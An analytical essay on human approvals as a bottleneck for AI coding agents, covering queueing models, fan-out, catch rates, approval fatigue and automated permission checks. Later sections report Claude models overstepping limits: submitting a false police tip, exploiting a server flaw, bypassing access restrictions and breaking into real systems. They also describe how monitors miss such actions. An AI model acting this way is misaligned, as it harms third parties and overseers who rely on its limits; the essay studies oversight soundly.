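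Timing should end when the result is ready to use, so a session left open after the fix is live adds nothing to b. Time the person spends on another agent also adds nothing unless it delays this task.

However, b can include time that doesn't depend on people, such as a test suite that takes half an hour no matter how fast the model writes. To measure this time, the team can repeat both runs in a test environment where software approves everything immediately. If b is half an hour there, the human part of the original five hours is 4.5 hours.

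A single pair of runs would rarely be enough to estimate b, because waits vary so much. Suppose elapsed times have a standard deviation of one hour from run to run. With k = 2, the estimate of b from one pair then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 hours, and about 20 pairs are needed to reduce this to half an hour. With k = 10, five pairs are enough. If the person approved the same work twice, the second decision would also be quicker. Giving the two agents similar tasks, assigned at random and run at random times of day, avoids this.

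Computer scientists have used this method since 1990, when Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed estimating a program's serial fraction from its measured speedup. Their metric solves Amdahl's formula for the serial fraction. Let ψ be T₁/T₂, the speedup of the faster run over the slower one. With k in place of the number of processors, the Karp–Flatt metric is

e = (1/ψ − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

In the example ψ is 9/7 and k is 2, so e = (7/9 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 5/9, or 56%. This is b as a share of the slower run, and it equals Mathews's human share H if all of b is human time, but calculating e doesn't require timing the person. As with H, 1/e (here 1.8) is a limit on further gains over the slower run, not over unaided work.

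The metric is most useful with three or more speeds. Programmers watch whether e rises as they add processors, since that means the overhead is growing and a fixed serial part isn't the whole explanation. For agents, it tests whether waits stay the same as the agent gets faster. The table starts from the nine-hour run at r = 10 and shows e for three invented cases:

| Total waiting at r = 10, 20, 40 and 100 | e at r = 20 | e at r = 40 | e at r = 100 |
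|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 hours | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Falls from 5 hours to 4.5, 4 and 3.5 | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| Rises from 5 hours to 5.5, 6 and 6.5 | 67% | 70% | 74% |

Waits might get shorter because a person who expects the next request within a minute stays at the screen instead of going to a meeting, or longer because requests arrive faster than a busy approver can answer them. If e isn't constant, it no longer exactly equals the waiting share of the nine-hour run, but the direction in which e changes still shows whether waits are getting longer or shorter.

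The same test could show how much of the 80% delays results. An agent 2.5 times as fast would deliver results only 12% sooner if all the waiting in Anthropic's sessions delayed them, and 60% sooner if none of it did. If results arrived 30% sooner, e would be 50%, meaning that half of the original time to a result didn't depend on the agent's speed.

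## One person approving the work of many agents

When an agent waits 12 minutes for someone to look at its request, its task is delayed by that long, but the person may lose no time, because they may be working on another agent's request. The limit on one task's speed therefore differs from the limit on throughput, the total work finished per hour across all tasks.

In the 40-hour example, with two hours' worth of work per approval, 12 minutes of latency and three-minute decisions, the ceiling for one task is m/w = 8. But a person who always has another request ready can make 20 decisions an hour, each of which releases two hours' worth of work. The limit on throughput is

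m/d = 40 hours of work per hour of attention

The throughput limit does not depend on latency, which changes what is worth improving. Cutting latency helps a single task the most but leaves the throughput limit at 40. Halving the decision time doubles that limit to 80, though it barely raises the ceiling for one task.

The limit is per hour of attention, so someone who spends two hours a day on approvals can cover at most 80 hours of agent work a day, however many agents are running. If review time grows in proportion to the work, at 0.025 hours of review per hour of work, the limit is 40 hours of work per hour of review at any check-in interval.

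### How many agents one person can keep busy

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem for two decades. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. A robot works alone for a while (its neglect time) and then needs the person for a while (the interaction effort). Fan-out is the sum of the two divided by the interaction effort. For an agent that stops for approval, the neglect time is its running time between approvals, m/r, and the interaction effort is d:

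fan-out = (m/r + d)/d

At r = 10, each agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, so one person can keep five agents busy. At r = 100, each agent runs for only 72 seconds, and fan-out drops to 1.4. Doubling the check-in interval to four hours of work raises fan-out to 9 at r = 10 and 1.8 at r = 100.

After the drop from 5 to 1.4, the person still gets through 40 hours' worth of work per hour, but needs fewer agents to do it. A high fan-out can mean only that the agents are slow. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, which doesn't help someone who wants it to reach its target soon.

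In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the effect of robot speed by having people race to find targets in a maze with simulated robots. They gave each person more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were moving on average. With robots that could bounce off obstacles, this number fell from 4.44 to 1.62 when the robots moved five times as fast. The estimated effort per robot also fell by 28%, probably because people had fewer active robots to monitor and switch between. But Olsen and Wood calculated effort from fan-out, so it isn't an independent measurement.

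Their formula divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If an agent is blocked while the person deals with it, the formula leaves that agent out of the count, so it gives 4 agents instead of 5 at r = 10. *The human is the new bottleneck* applies the same ratio to AI agents. In it, a chief executive who has five to 20 agents on busy days reports coping well with about half a dozen.

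Both formulas describe an ideal operator. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists their assumptions: requests never overlap, and the operator answers at once and always attends to the right vehicle. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured the delays when these assumptions don't hold. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Adding these waits to the formula cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface, although only three people used each interface.

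That correction doesn't carry over directly to approvals. A neglected drone may fly into danger, so waiting limits how many drones one person can safely control. An agent waiting for approval stays where it is, and the person can offset the delay by keeping more tasks open. If every request waits 12 minutes before the person gets to it, keeping the person busy at r = 10 takes nine agents instead of five.

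Unnoticed requests are a problem in both settings. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding agents. Most of them usually ran three at once, often to fill the time spent waiting for another agent. They reported not noticing when agents stalled or needed input. A missed request delays the task, and it also reduces throughput if the person has nothing else to do in the meantime.

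### The queue at the approver

Requests rarely arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and decision times also vary at random (technically, both follow exponential distributions). If ρ is the approver's utilisation, meaning the share of time spent on decisions, the average number of requests present is ρ/(1 − ρ). This includes the one the person is deciding. The average wait from request to answer is w = d/(1 − ρ). With three-minute decisions and two hours of work per approval:

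| Utilisation, ρ | Requests present | Wait per approval, w | Ceiling for one task | Throughput (hours of work per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 4 | 15 minutes | 8 | 32 |
| 90% | 9 | 30 minutes | 4 | 36 |
| 95% | 19 | 60 minutes | 2 | 38 |

The 80% row has the same waits as the 40-hour example, so the 12 minutes of latency there could come entirely from other agents' requests. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% increases throughput by 19% but cuts the ceiling for one task to a quarter. In this model, throughput and the single-task ceiling always add up to 40, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse above 70% utilisation. At 70%, the ceiling would be 12 and the throughput 28.

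The queue roughly doubles each time spare capacity, 1 − ρ, halves. People often describe this growth as exponential. Mathews, for example, writes that utilisation increases queue size "exponentially" and gives the figures 4, 9 and 19. But exponential growth multiplies the queue by the same factor for each equal step in utilisation. An exponential curve through 4 at 80% and 9 at 90% would reach only 13.5 at 95% and about 20 at 100%, while the actual queue reaches 19 at 95% and has no finite average at 100%. For an overloaded approver, cutting requests by about 5% lowers utilisation from 95% to 90% and halves the wait.

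The formula also assumes that requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. That may be reasonable for someone who approves requests from a whole company's agents. But a developer with five agents can never have more than five requests open, because each agent stops after asking. Mathews warns that five parallel agents push queue times "toward infinity", which can't happen if each agent waits for approval. The next table includes this limit on open requests. It assumes that the person is always available and that running times and decision times vary randomly around the same averages as before.

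| Agents | Throughput at r = 10 | Speedup of each task at r = 10 | Throughput at r = 100 | Speedup of each task at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.7 | 38 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.4 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 |

At r = 10, five agents should keep the approver fully busy according to the fan-out formula, but their combined throughput is only 32 times human speed, out of a possible 40, because requests sometimes arrive together and sometimes there are none. Ten agents bring throughput close to the limit, but each task slows from 6.4 times human speed to 4. Another ten add almost no throughput and slow each task to twice human speed. With 20 agents, each one runs for 12 minutes of every hour and waits for the other 48, even though the approver is working at full capacity. This 80% waiting share is the same as that reported for Anthropic's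 interactive sessions.

Variation in decision times matters as well. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review with a standard formula from queueing theory, in which the average time before the person starts on a request is

a = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × d

where v is the variance of the decision time divided by the square of its mean. At 80% utilisation, if every decision takes exactly three minutes, v is zero and a is six minutes. Suppose instead that 95% of decisions take one minute and 5% take 41. The mean is still three minutes, but a rises to 57. Most requests then need a minute of attention and wait nearly an hour for it.

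Bartolucci and Vivo use this to show how AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make queues longer. If most drafts need a brief check but a few contain errors that come back later for long repairs, those repairs delay every task behind them. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how common this is. They also predict that reviewers will check less when the queue is long, whereas the tables here assume decision times stay the same.

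An approver can shorten the average wait for a decision by choosing which request to handle first. If a one-minute request and a 41-minute review are both waiting, their waits are one and 42 minutes if the request goes first, and 42 and 41 minutes if the review does. The review may be more urgent, though. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several agents sharing one person who can answer only one question at a time. They proved that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best, because adding a third task can reverse which of two others should go first.

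Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulations, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three simple rules for when to ask. In a test with real AI agents, when the person was rarely available and searching for answers was expensive, it saved 11% compared with a method that ignored the other agents, though results varied widely. When the person was always available, the two methods did about equally well. Much of the benefit comes from agents finding answers themselves, so I expect the method to help less with approvals, which an agent can't give itself.

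### Switching between tasks

*The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) compares the developer to the "global interpreter lock" in standard versions of the programming language Python. A program can start many threads of work, but the lock allows only one at a time to run Python code. Agents can likewise all run at once, but any work that needs real judgment has to wait for the one developer. Starting eight agents therefore lengthens the queue for the developer's judgment without speeding it up.

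The comparison fits the throughput limit well, because an agent needs the lock only while the person is deciding. But Osmani's claim that throughput equals the rate of review holds only once there are enough agents to keep the reviewer busy. Until then, adding agents raises throughput, as the step from one agent to five at r = 10 shows. Osmani recommends running only as many agents as one can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". A blocking approval enforces part of this limit, since a waiting agent can't produce more work to review.

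Osmani also describes a cost that the tables leave out. Each time developers return to an agent, they have to remember what it was doing and why, which takes minutes and never works perfectly. If this takes s hours per approval, the throughput limit falls to

m/(d + s)

Adding two minutes of switching to every three-minute decision lowers the limit from 40 to 24, and fan-out at r = 10 from 5 to 3.4. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are, because the effort this takes grows with the number of robots.

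Switching from one's own work to reviewing also takes time. Suppose each switch takes five minutes. A person who handles one approval at a time then spends eight minutes on each, which limits throughput to 15. Handling four in one sitting takes 17 minutes and raises the limit to 28. Osmani recommends batching for the same reason. But the first request has to wait for the other three, so batching slows individual tasks unless the requests would have been waiting anyway.

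Better software can help with some of this. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers plan parallel work, logs what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. In a trial with 16 developers, the tool let them complete 63% more short coding tickets in the same time and supervise one more agent at their peak. The developers reported less effort spent on tracking and switching, but no significant improvement in their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents. That suggests the tool mostly reduced latency and switching time, and did less to make decisions easier.

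### Adding a second approver

Adding a second approver with the same skills raises the throughput limit from 40 to 80. But the 40-hour job still contains 20 three-minute decisions, made one after another, which take an hour no matter who makes them. The speedup for that job therefore can't exceed m/d = 40. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models tasks that an AI passes on to people. In that model, the total rate of review rises with the number of reviewers only while each has a separate request to work on. If only one request is open, the second reviewer has nothing to do unless the two can divide the reading.

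A second approver can still speed up one task a great deal by shortening the queue. If one approver is at 80% utilisation and a colleague starts taking requests from the same queue, average latency falls from 12 minutes to about 34 seconds, and the ceiling for one task rises from 8 to about 34. If the number of requests then doubles, both approvers are at 80% utilisation, but latency is 5.3 minutes, compared with 12 if each had a separate queue. *Multiserver queueing for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (Powel and Morgansen, 2012) showed that sharing a queue in this way can raise the number of vehicles per operator.

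These gains depend on either person being able to judge any request. If the colleague has to learn the background each time, the time spent learning uses up part of the extra capacity. Requiring both people to approve every request removes the throughput gain entirely, because each of them has to make every decision.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses the same queueing model to connect approval rules with staffing. A company that requires approval for more kinds of actions also gives its approvers more work, so it can't sensibly choose the rule and the number of approvers separately. The system refuses an action if no one can review it while it could still be undone. This prevents actions from going ahead unreviewed when the queue is long, but at an understaffed company the system would refuse requests only because no one had time to review them.

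### Splitting one task among several agents

Several agents can also work on the same task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested how well Amdahl's law predicts the gain. Teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 wrote 20 short Python functions for a maths library, a data analysis or a drawing program. Some functions formed a chain in which each one needed the one before it:

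| Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Share treated as parallel | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 4 | 20% | 1.2 |

The serial part here is the structure of the task. Nobody had to approve anything, so the experiment doesn't measure human bottlenecks.

When the researchers assigned the functions in advance, teams gained most on the tasks with 18 independent functions, where the speedup was 2.19, and almost nothing on those with the longest chain of dependent functions. The 2.19 speedup was significantly below Amdahl's limit, though the shortfall was not significant for Claude's teams alone. Across all the tasks, the median speedup was 1.36. When agents chose their own functions, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. These teams overwrote each other's files, tried to write functions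 before the ones they depended on, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with four for teams with assigned functions.

The gap may be larger than Amdahl's law suggests, because the formula leaves out overlap between serial and parallel work. One agent could work through the chain of dependent functions while the others wrote the independent ones. If every function takes equally long, five agents could finish the three kinds of task 5, 2 and 1.25 times as fast as one agent.

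Newer models seem to work better in teams. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 90.7 on ten programming tasks when it worked alone and 95.5 when it could use parallel subagents, which cost 3.1 times as much. In longer runs, teams were ahead after the same amount of time, unless an edit broke code that other parts depended on.

For a task with approvals, a team of agents is equivalent to one faster agent. On the 40-hour job at r = 10, a team that worked 2.19 times as fast as one agent and needed the same 20 approvals would raise the speedup from 4.4 to 5.9, but the ceiling would still be 8.

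## What an approval catches and when it is worth the wait

So far the model has treated an approval as a delay and nothing else. Its purpose is to stop harmful actions, so whether the delay is worth it depends on how many it stops. The catch rate, c, is the share of harmful actions that a check stops. (Earlier, c stood for hours of review per hour of work, and q for a serial share. Both letters have new meanings here.)

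Suppose a fraction q of the actions that reach an approval gate are harmful, and each does damage D if nobody stops it. The expected loss per action is q·D without the gate and q·(1 − c)·D with it, so the gate saves q·c·D. In return, the agent waits for w hours. If an hour of its time is worth V, the gate pays when

q·c·D > V·w

This leaves out the approver's own time and the cost of stopping harmless actions by mistake, which both make a gate harder to justify.

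Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful (q = 0.001) and D is $10,000. A perfect check then saves an average of $10 per action. If an hour of skilled work is worth $50, an agent at r = 10 produces $500 worth of work per hour. A 15-minute wait therefore costs $125, so even a perfect reviewer isn't worth that wait for an average action of this kind. The longest wait worth accepting is 72 seconds at r = 10 and about seven seconds at r = 100, where V is ten times as high.

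V rises with r only if the agent must sit idle during the wait and its extra output is worth as much per unit as before. If the team can start another agent in the meantime, V is only what the team loses by getting this one result later, which may be small and may not depend on r.

### People and an automated check on the same commands

Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with a trial on 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one, and the vendor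 recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In the example above, those catch rates give:

| Check | Saving per action | Longest wait worth accepting at r = 10 | Longest wait worth accepting at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | $1.36 | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Auto mode | $8.90 | 64 seconds | 6 seconds |

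An automated check that takes two seconds (an invented figure) would be worth the wait at both r = 10 and r = 100. A person would have to notice the request, read it and answer within ten seconds at r = 10. At r = 100 the limit would be one second, which nobody could meet. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a 15-minute wait at r = 10 would be justified only if the damage D exceeded about $919,000 at the testers' catch rate, or $140,000 at auto mode's.

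It's hard to say how well 13.6% describes developers at work. The testers had little to lose if a command wiped someone else's test environment, which probably made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. Still, the gap is too large for a moderate bias to close.

The trial's more serious omission is that Anthropic doesn't report false alarms for either the testers or auto mode. This matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. Those actions were different from the trial's, and the version of the check may have been too, so the 0.4% can't strictly be combined with auto mode's score in the trial.

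If they did, and one action in 1,000 were harmful, a million actions would produce 890 correct blocks and about 4,000 mistaken ones. A mistaken block does little harm here because Claude gets the reason for the refusal and tries another approach. Claude Code asks the person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each mistaken block wastes two minutes of the agent's time (another invented figure), mistaken blocks cost about seven cents per action at r = 10. The check's quick first stage would by itself block 8.5% of harmless actions, which would cost $1.42 per action, slightly more than the testers' approvals save. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags and removes most of these mistaken blocks.

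The testers in the trial also caught little that the automated check missed. They stopped six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16. If people review as these testers did, asking them to approve everything that auto mode allows would therefore save only about six cents per action.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The sessions were also graded by an AI model.

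Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, which would raise the ceiling on speedup ninefold if waits stayed the same length. But team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode shipped only about 25% more pull requests. If the whole gain came from removing waits, they had taken up a fifth of the time. Adopters may differ from other users, and writing code is only one part of shipping it, so 25% is a rough guide at best.

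### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. In the trial, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. That drop would cut the saving per action in the example from $1.70 to 50 cents. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, some of the decline could be due to which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

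Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This is the figure people quote most often, but by itself it is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if only one in 1,000 were harmful. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But users often reject a plan simply because they don't like it, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much harm they catch.

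Many people turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. A disabled prompt catches no mistakes, and a team that relies on approvals it configured a year ago may have fewer of them than it thinks.

Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin, another coding agent. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more approving. Changes in how much reviewers commented fit habituation better than growing trust alone, though reviewers might also have learned that the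 agents were good.

The approval rate can rise because agents make fewer harmful mistakes or because reviewers catch fewer of them. The paper argues that the practical outcome is the same either way. That may be true of the person's workload, but it isn't true of safety, because the damage that gets through per action, q·(1 − c)·D, falls in the first case and rises in the second.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that older research on security warnings found the same decline in attention. That research also found that people often don't understand the permission requests they see. Most of it concerned phones and browsers. Coding agents may be harder to supervise because a request can involve a command that the agent chose partway through the task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

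Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in a 1983 paper: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Someone who approves agents' code writes less code themselves, and so gets worse at spotting the agents' mistakes. On this view, resting between prompts restores an approver's attention but not their skill.

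They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next approval even less careful. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has shown it happening with approval prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The first answer seems stronger, because someone who trusts a bad search result can often check again, while someone who approves a bad deletion may be unable to undo it. Theirs is a position paper that draws mostly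 on related fields, so the trial's fall from 17% to 5% is more direct evidence about approvals than most of what they cite.

### Reading time and the catch rate

Fast approvals and careful approvals pull against each other because people need time to find problems. Suppose the catch rate depends on decision time as

c = 1 − e^(−d/τ)

with τ = 3 minutes. The curve is invented, but it has a reasonable shape: each further three minutes catches 63% of what would otherwise have slipped through. Ten seconds of reading gives a catch rate of 5%, three minutes gives 63% and ten minutes 96%.

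In the 40-hour example, the approver takes 12 minutes to get to each request and three to decide, and the speedup ceiling is 8. If they decide in ten seconds instead, the ceiling rises to 9.9. If they also sit at the screen and answer at once, it rises to 720. But deciding in ten seconds cuts the catch rate from 63% to 5%, which leaves the agent close to unsupervised. Cutting the 12-minute wait to two minutes and still taking three to decide raises the ceiling to 24 without lowering the catch rate, because the approver catches nothing while a request is waiting.

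A firm that weighs damage against time will read until another minute prevents less damage than it costs in idle agent time. For this curve, the best decision time is

d* = τ · ln(q·D/(V·τ))

when the quantity inside the logarithm is above 1, and zero otherwise. Take a risky type of action, with a 1% chance of $100,000 in damage, so that q·D is $1,000:

| | r = 10 (V = $500) | r = 100 (V = $5,000) |
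|---|---|---|
| Best decision time | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Catch rate | 97.5% | 75% |
| Expected damage that gets through, per action | $25 | $250 |
| Net gain from the gate with 12 minutes of latency | $783 | −$597 |
| Net gain from the gate with 2 minutes of latency | $866 | $237 |

With the faster agent, it is worth hurrying the reviewer and accepting ten times as much damage per action. At the usual latency, the gate is no longer worth the wait, although the action is as dangerous as before. Cutting latency to two minutes makes the gate worthwhile again. An overloaded approver has an even stronger reason to hurry, because each extra minute of reading holds up every agent in the queue.

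So the meaning of a rise in the ceiling depends on what caused it. A report that approvals have become faster should also give the catch rate, or at least give d separately from a.

### Asking less often and reading more carefully

The tension between speed and care is much weaker if people can choose which actions to check. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful one does $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10,000. Two invented policies use about the same amount of the approver's attention:

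- The approver sees all 100 actions, spends ten seconds on each and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones. With 50 seconds of latency each time, the agent waits for 100 minutes in total. The approvals prevent $1,360 of damage.
- The approver sees only the five riskiest actions, which account for 70% of the harm, and spends three minutes on each. At 15 minutes per approval the agent waits for 75 minutes. With a catch rate of 63%, the approvals prevent about $4,400.

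The second policy prevents three times as much damage, and the work finishes sooner under it even though each wait is 15 times as long. At r = 10, the waits cost $833 under the first policy and $625 under the second, so both policies prevent more damage than their waits cost. At r = 100, neither does unless the second also cuts latency to two minutes, which lowers its cost to about $2,100.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. When reviewers tire, sending them too many actions can make the whole system less safe. It adds that a guard has to limit how often it asks for approval, or an attacker could wear the reviewer out with a flood of requests.

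All this depends on knowing which five actions to pick. Irreversibility is a decent first filter, since only about one API tool call in 125 was irreversible in Anthropic's February study. A later review of the code would also miss some of those actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent can send a password to an outside website and still deliver a good bug fix.

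Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to save approvers' attention for the decisions that need it. Written limits can let the agent do routine things without asking, software can check whatever doesn't need judgment, and the agent can present related changes together. They also propose deliberately slowing some approvals, such as by having approvers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This makes d longer, but it makes approvers less likely to simply go along with the agent.

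A team has to measure c to find out whether any of this works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the approver finds, much as Anthropic's trial did. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an approver who knows the company tracks reading time can leave the window open without reading.

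### What an automated check can miss

Even if auto mode catches more than people do and answers in seconds, Anthropic advises keeping human approval for high-stakes infrastructure, where it says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review. The trial compared auto mode with people's ordinary approval clicks, so it doesn't show that auto mode catches more than careful reviewers would.

The check may misread a situation in the same way as the agent if the two models had similar training, which is one reason for caution. When Anthropic described the design, the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging another. Anthropic reduces the risk by showing the check only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The check doesn't get the agent's own messages, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. It also doesn't get the web pages and files that the agent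 reads, which might contain hostile instructions.

The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code, when the user would know at once that they hadn't meant that.

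These 52 cases probably make people look better at catching harm than they are, since they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, and so exclude harm that nobody noticed. To test the check against deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic ones into records of real coding work. Anthropic's subsequent changes cut the check's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary use.

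The other reason for keeping people involved is responsibility. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and many organisations want a named person to answer for a decision that harms a customer. A person can explain why they approved something, and can lose the authority to approve if the explanation is poor. This can justify a gate that fails the inequality, but not a rushed one, because someone with ten seconds and a one-line description can take the blame for a decision but can't really make it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the approver shouldn't benefit when the output goes through. Developers who approve their own agent's work usually fail this condition.

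### Finding out two months later

The damage D also depends on how soon someone notices. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

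Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had flagged it as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That is probably fair for the direct harm, but Anthropic had to notify each agency and brief the White House.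 It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A rule requiring approval before Claude submitted any form on a live site would have given a person the chance to stop the tip. The person might not have read it, especially if it was the sixtieth form that evening. An automated check might also have missed it if it worked from the same instructions, since they didn't forbid submitting forms.

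Searching for harm afterwards can miss incidents and require a lot of review. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, was not found until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely. The wider search found no other incidents as serious as those four.

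## Whether the ceiling makes human control uncompetitive

The waiting cost ratio, 1 + r·w/m, has no upper limit. A firm that keeps its approvals therefore falls further behind a rival without them each time agents get faster, and it might seem to follow that competition will wear away human control. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. People's waits do not shrink as agents speed up.
2. Rivals can drop their approvals.
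3. Nothing else slows both sides equally.
4. Competition rewards short elapsed times.
5. An AI system stays correctable only if it has to stop for approval.

If all five claims hold, developers will face pressure to build systems that people are less able to correct. The claim about correctability is the weakest, and without it the argument shows only that approvals slow work down. The other four hold in some kinds of work but not in others.

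### Shorter waits and rivals without approvals

Even if waits stay the same length, the supervised agent doesn't fall further behind as long as m grows as fast as r. If the firm chooses the interval that minimises waiting and rework, m grows only with the square root of r, and the waiting cost ratio becomes 1 + √(2λwr). With the earlier illustrative values of one error per 100 hours of work and 12-minute waits, the ratio is 1.2 at r = 10 and 3 at r = 1,000, or 4.5 if someone also has to check the redone work. If the agent instead needed approval after every two hours of work, the ratio would be 2 at r = 10 and 101 at r = 1,000. So a firm that adjusts the interval falls behind much less than one that keeps it at two hours, provided it can undo the agent's errors.

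Dropping approvals can be as easy as changing a setting, and many Claude Code users have done it. But most companies hadn't removed human involvement entirely by early 2026. In its February study, Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls on its public API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person was involved in some way in at most 73% of calls.

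Law can require all competitors to keep human approval steps, but it rarely does. Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect, the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in it or stop it. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for most other high-risk systems.

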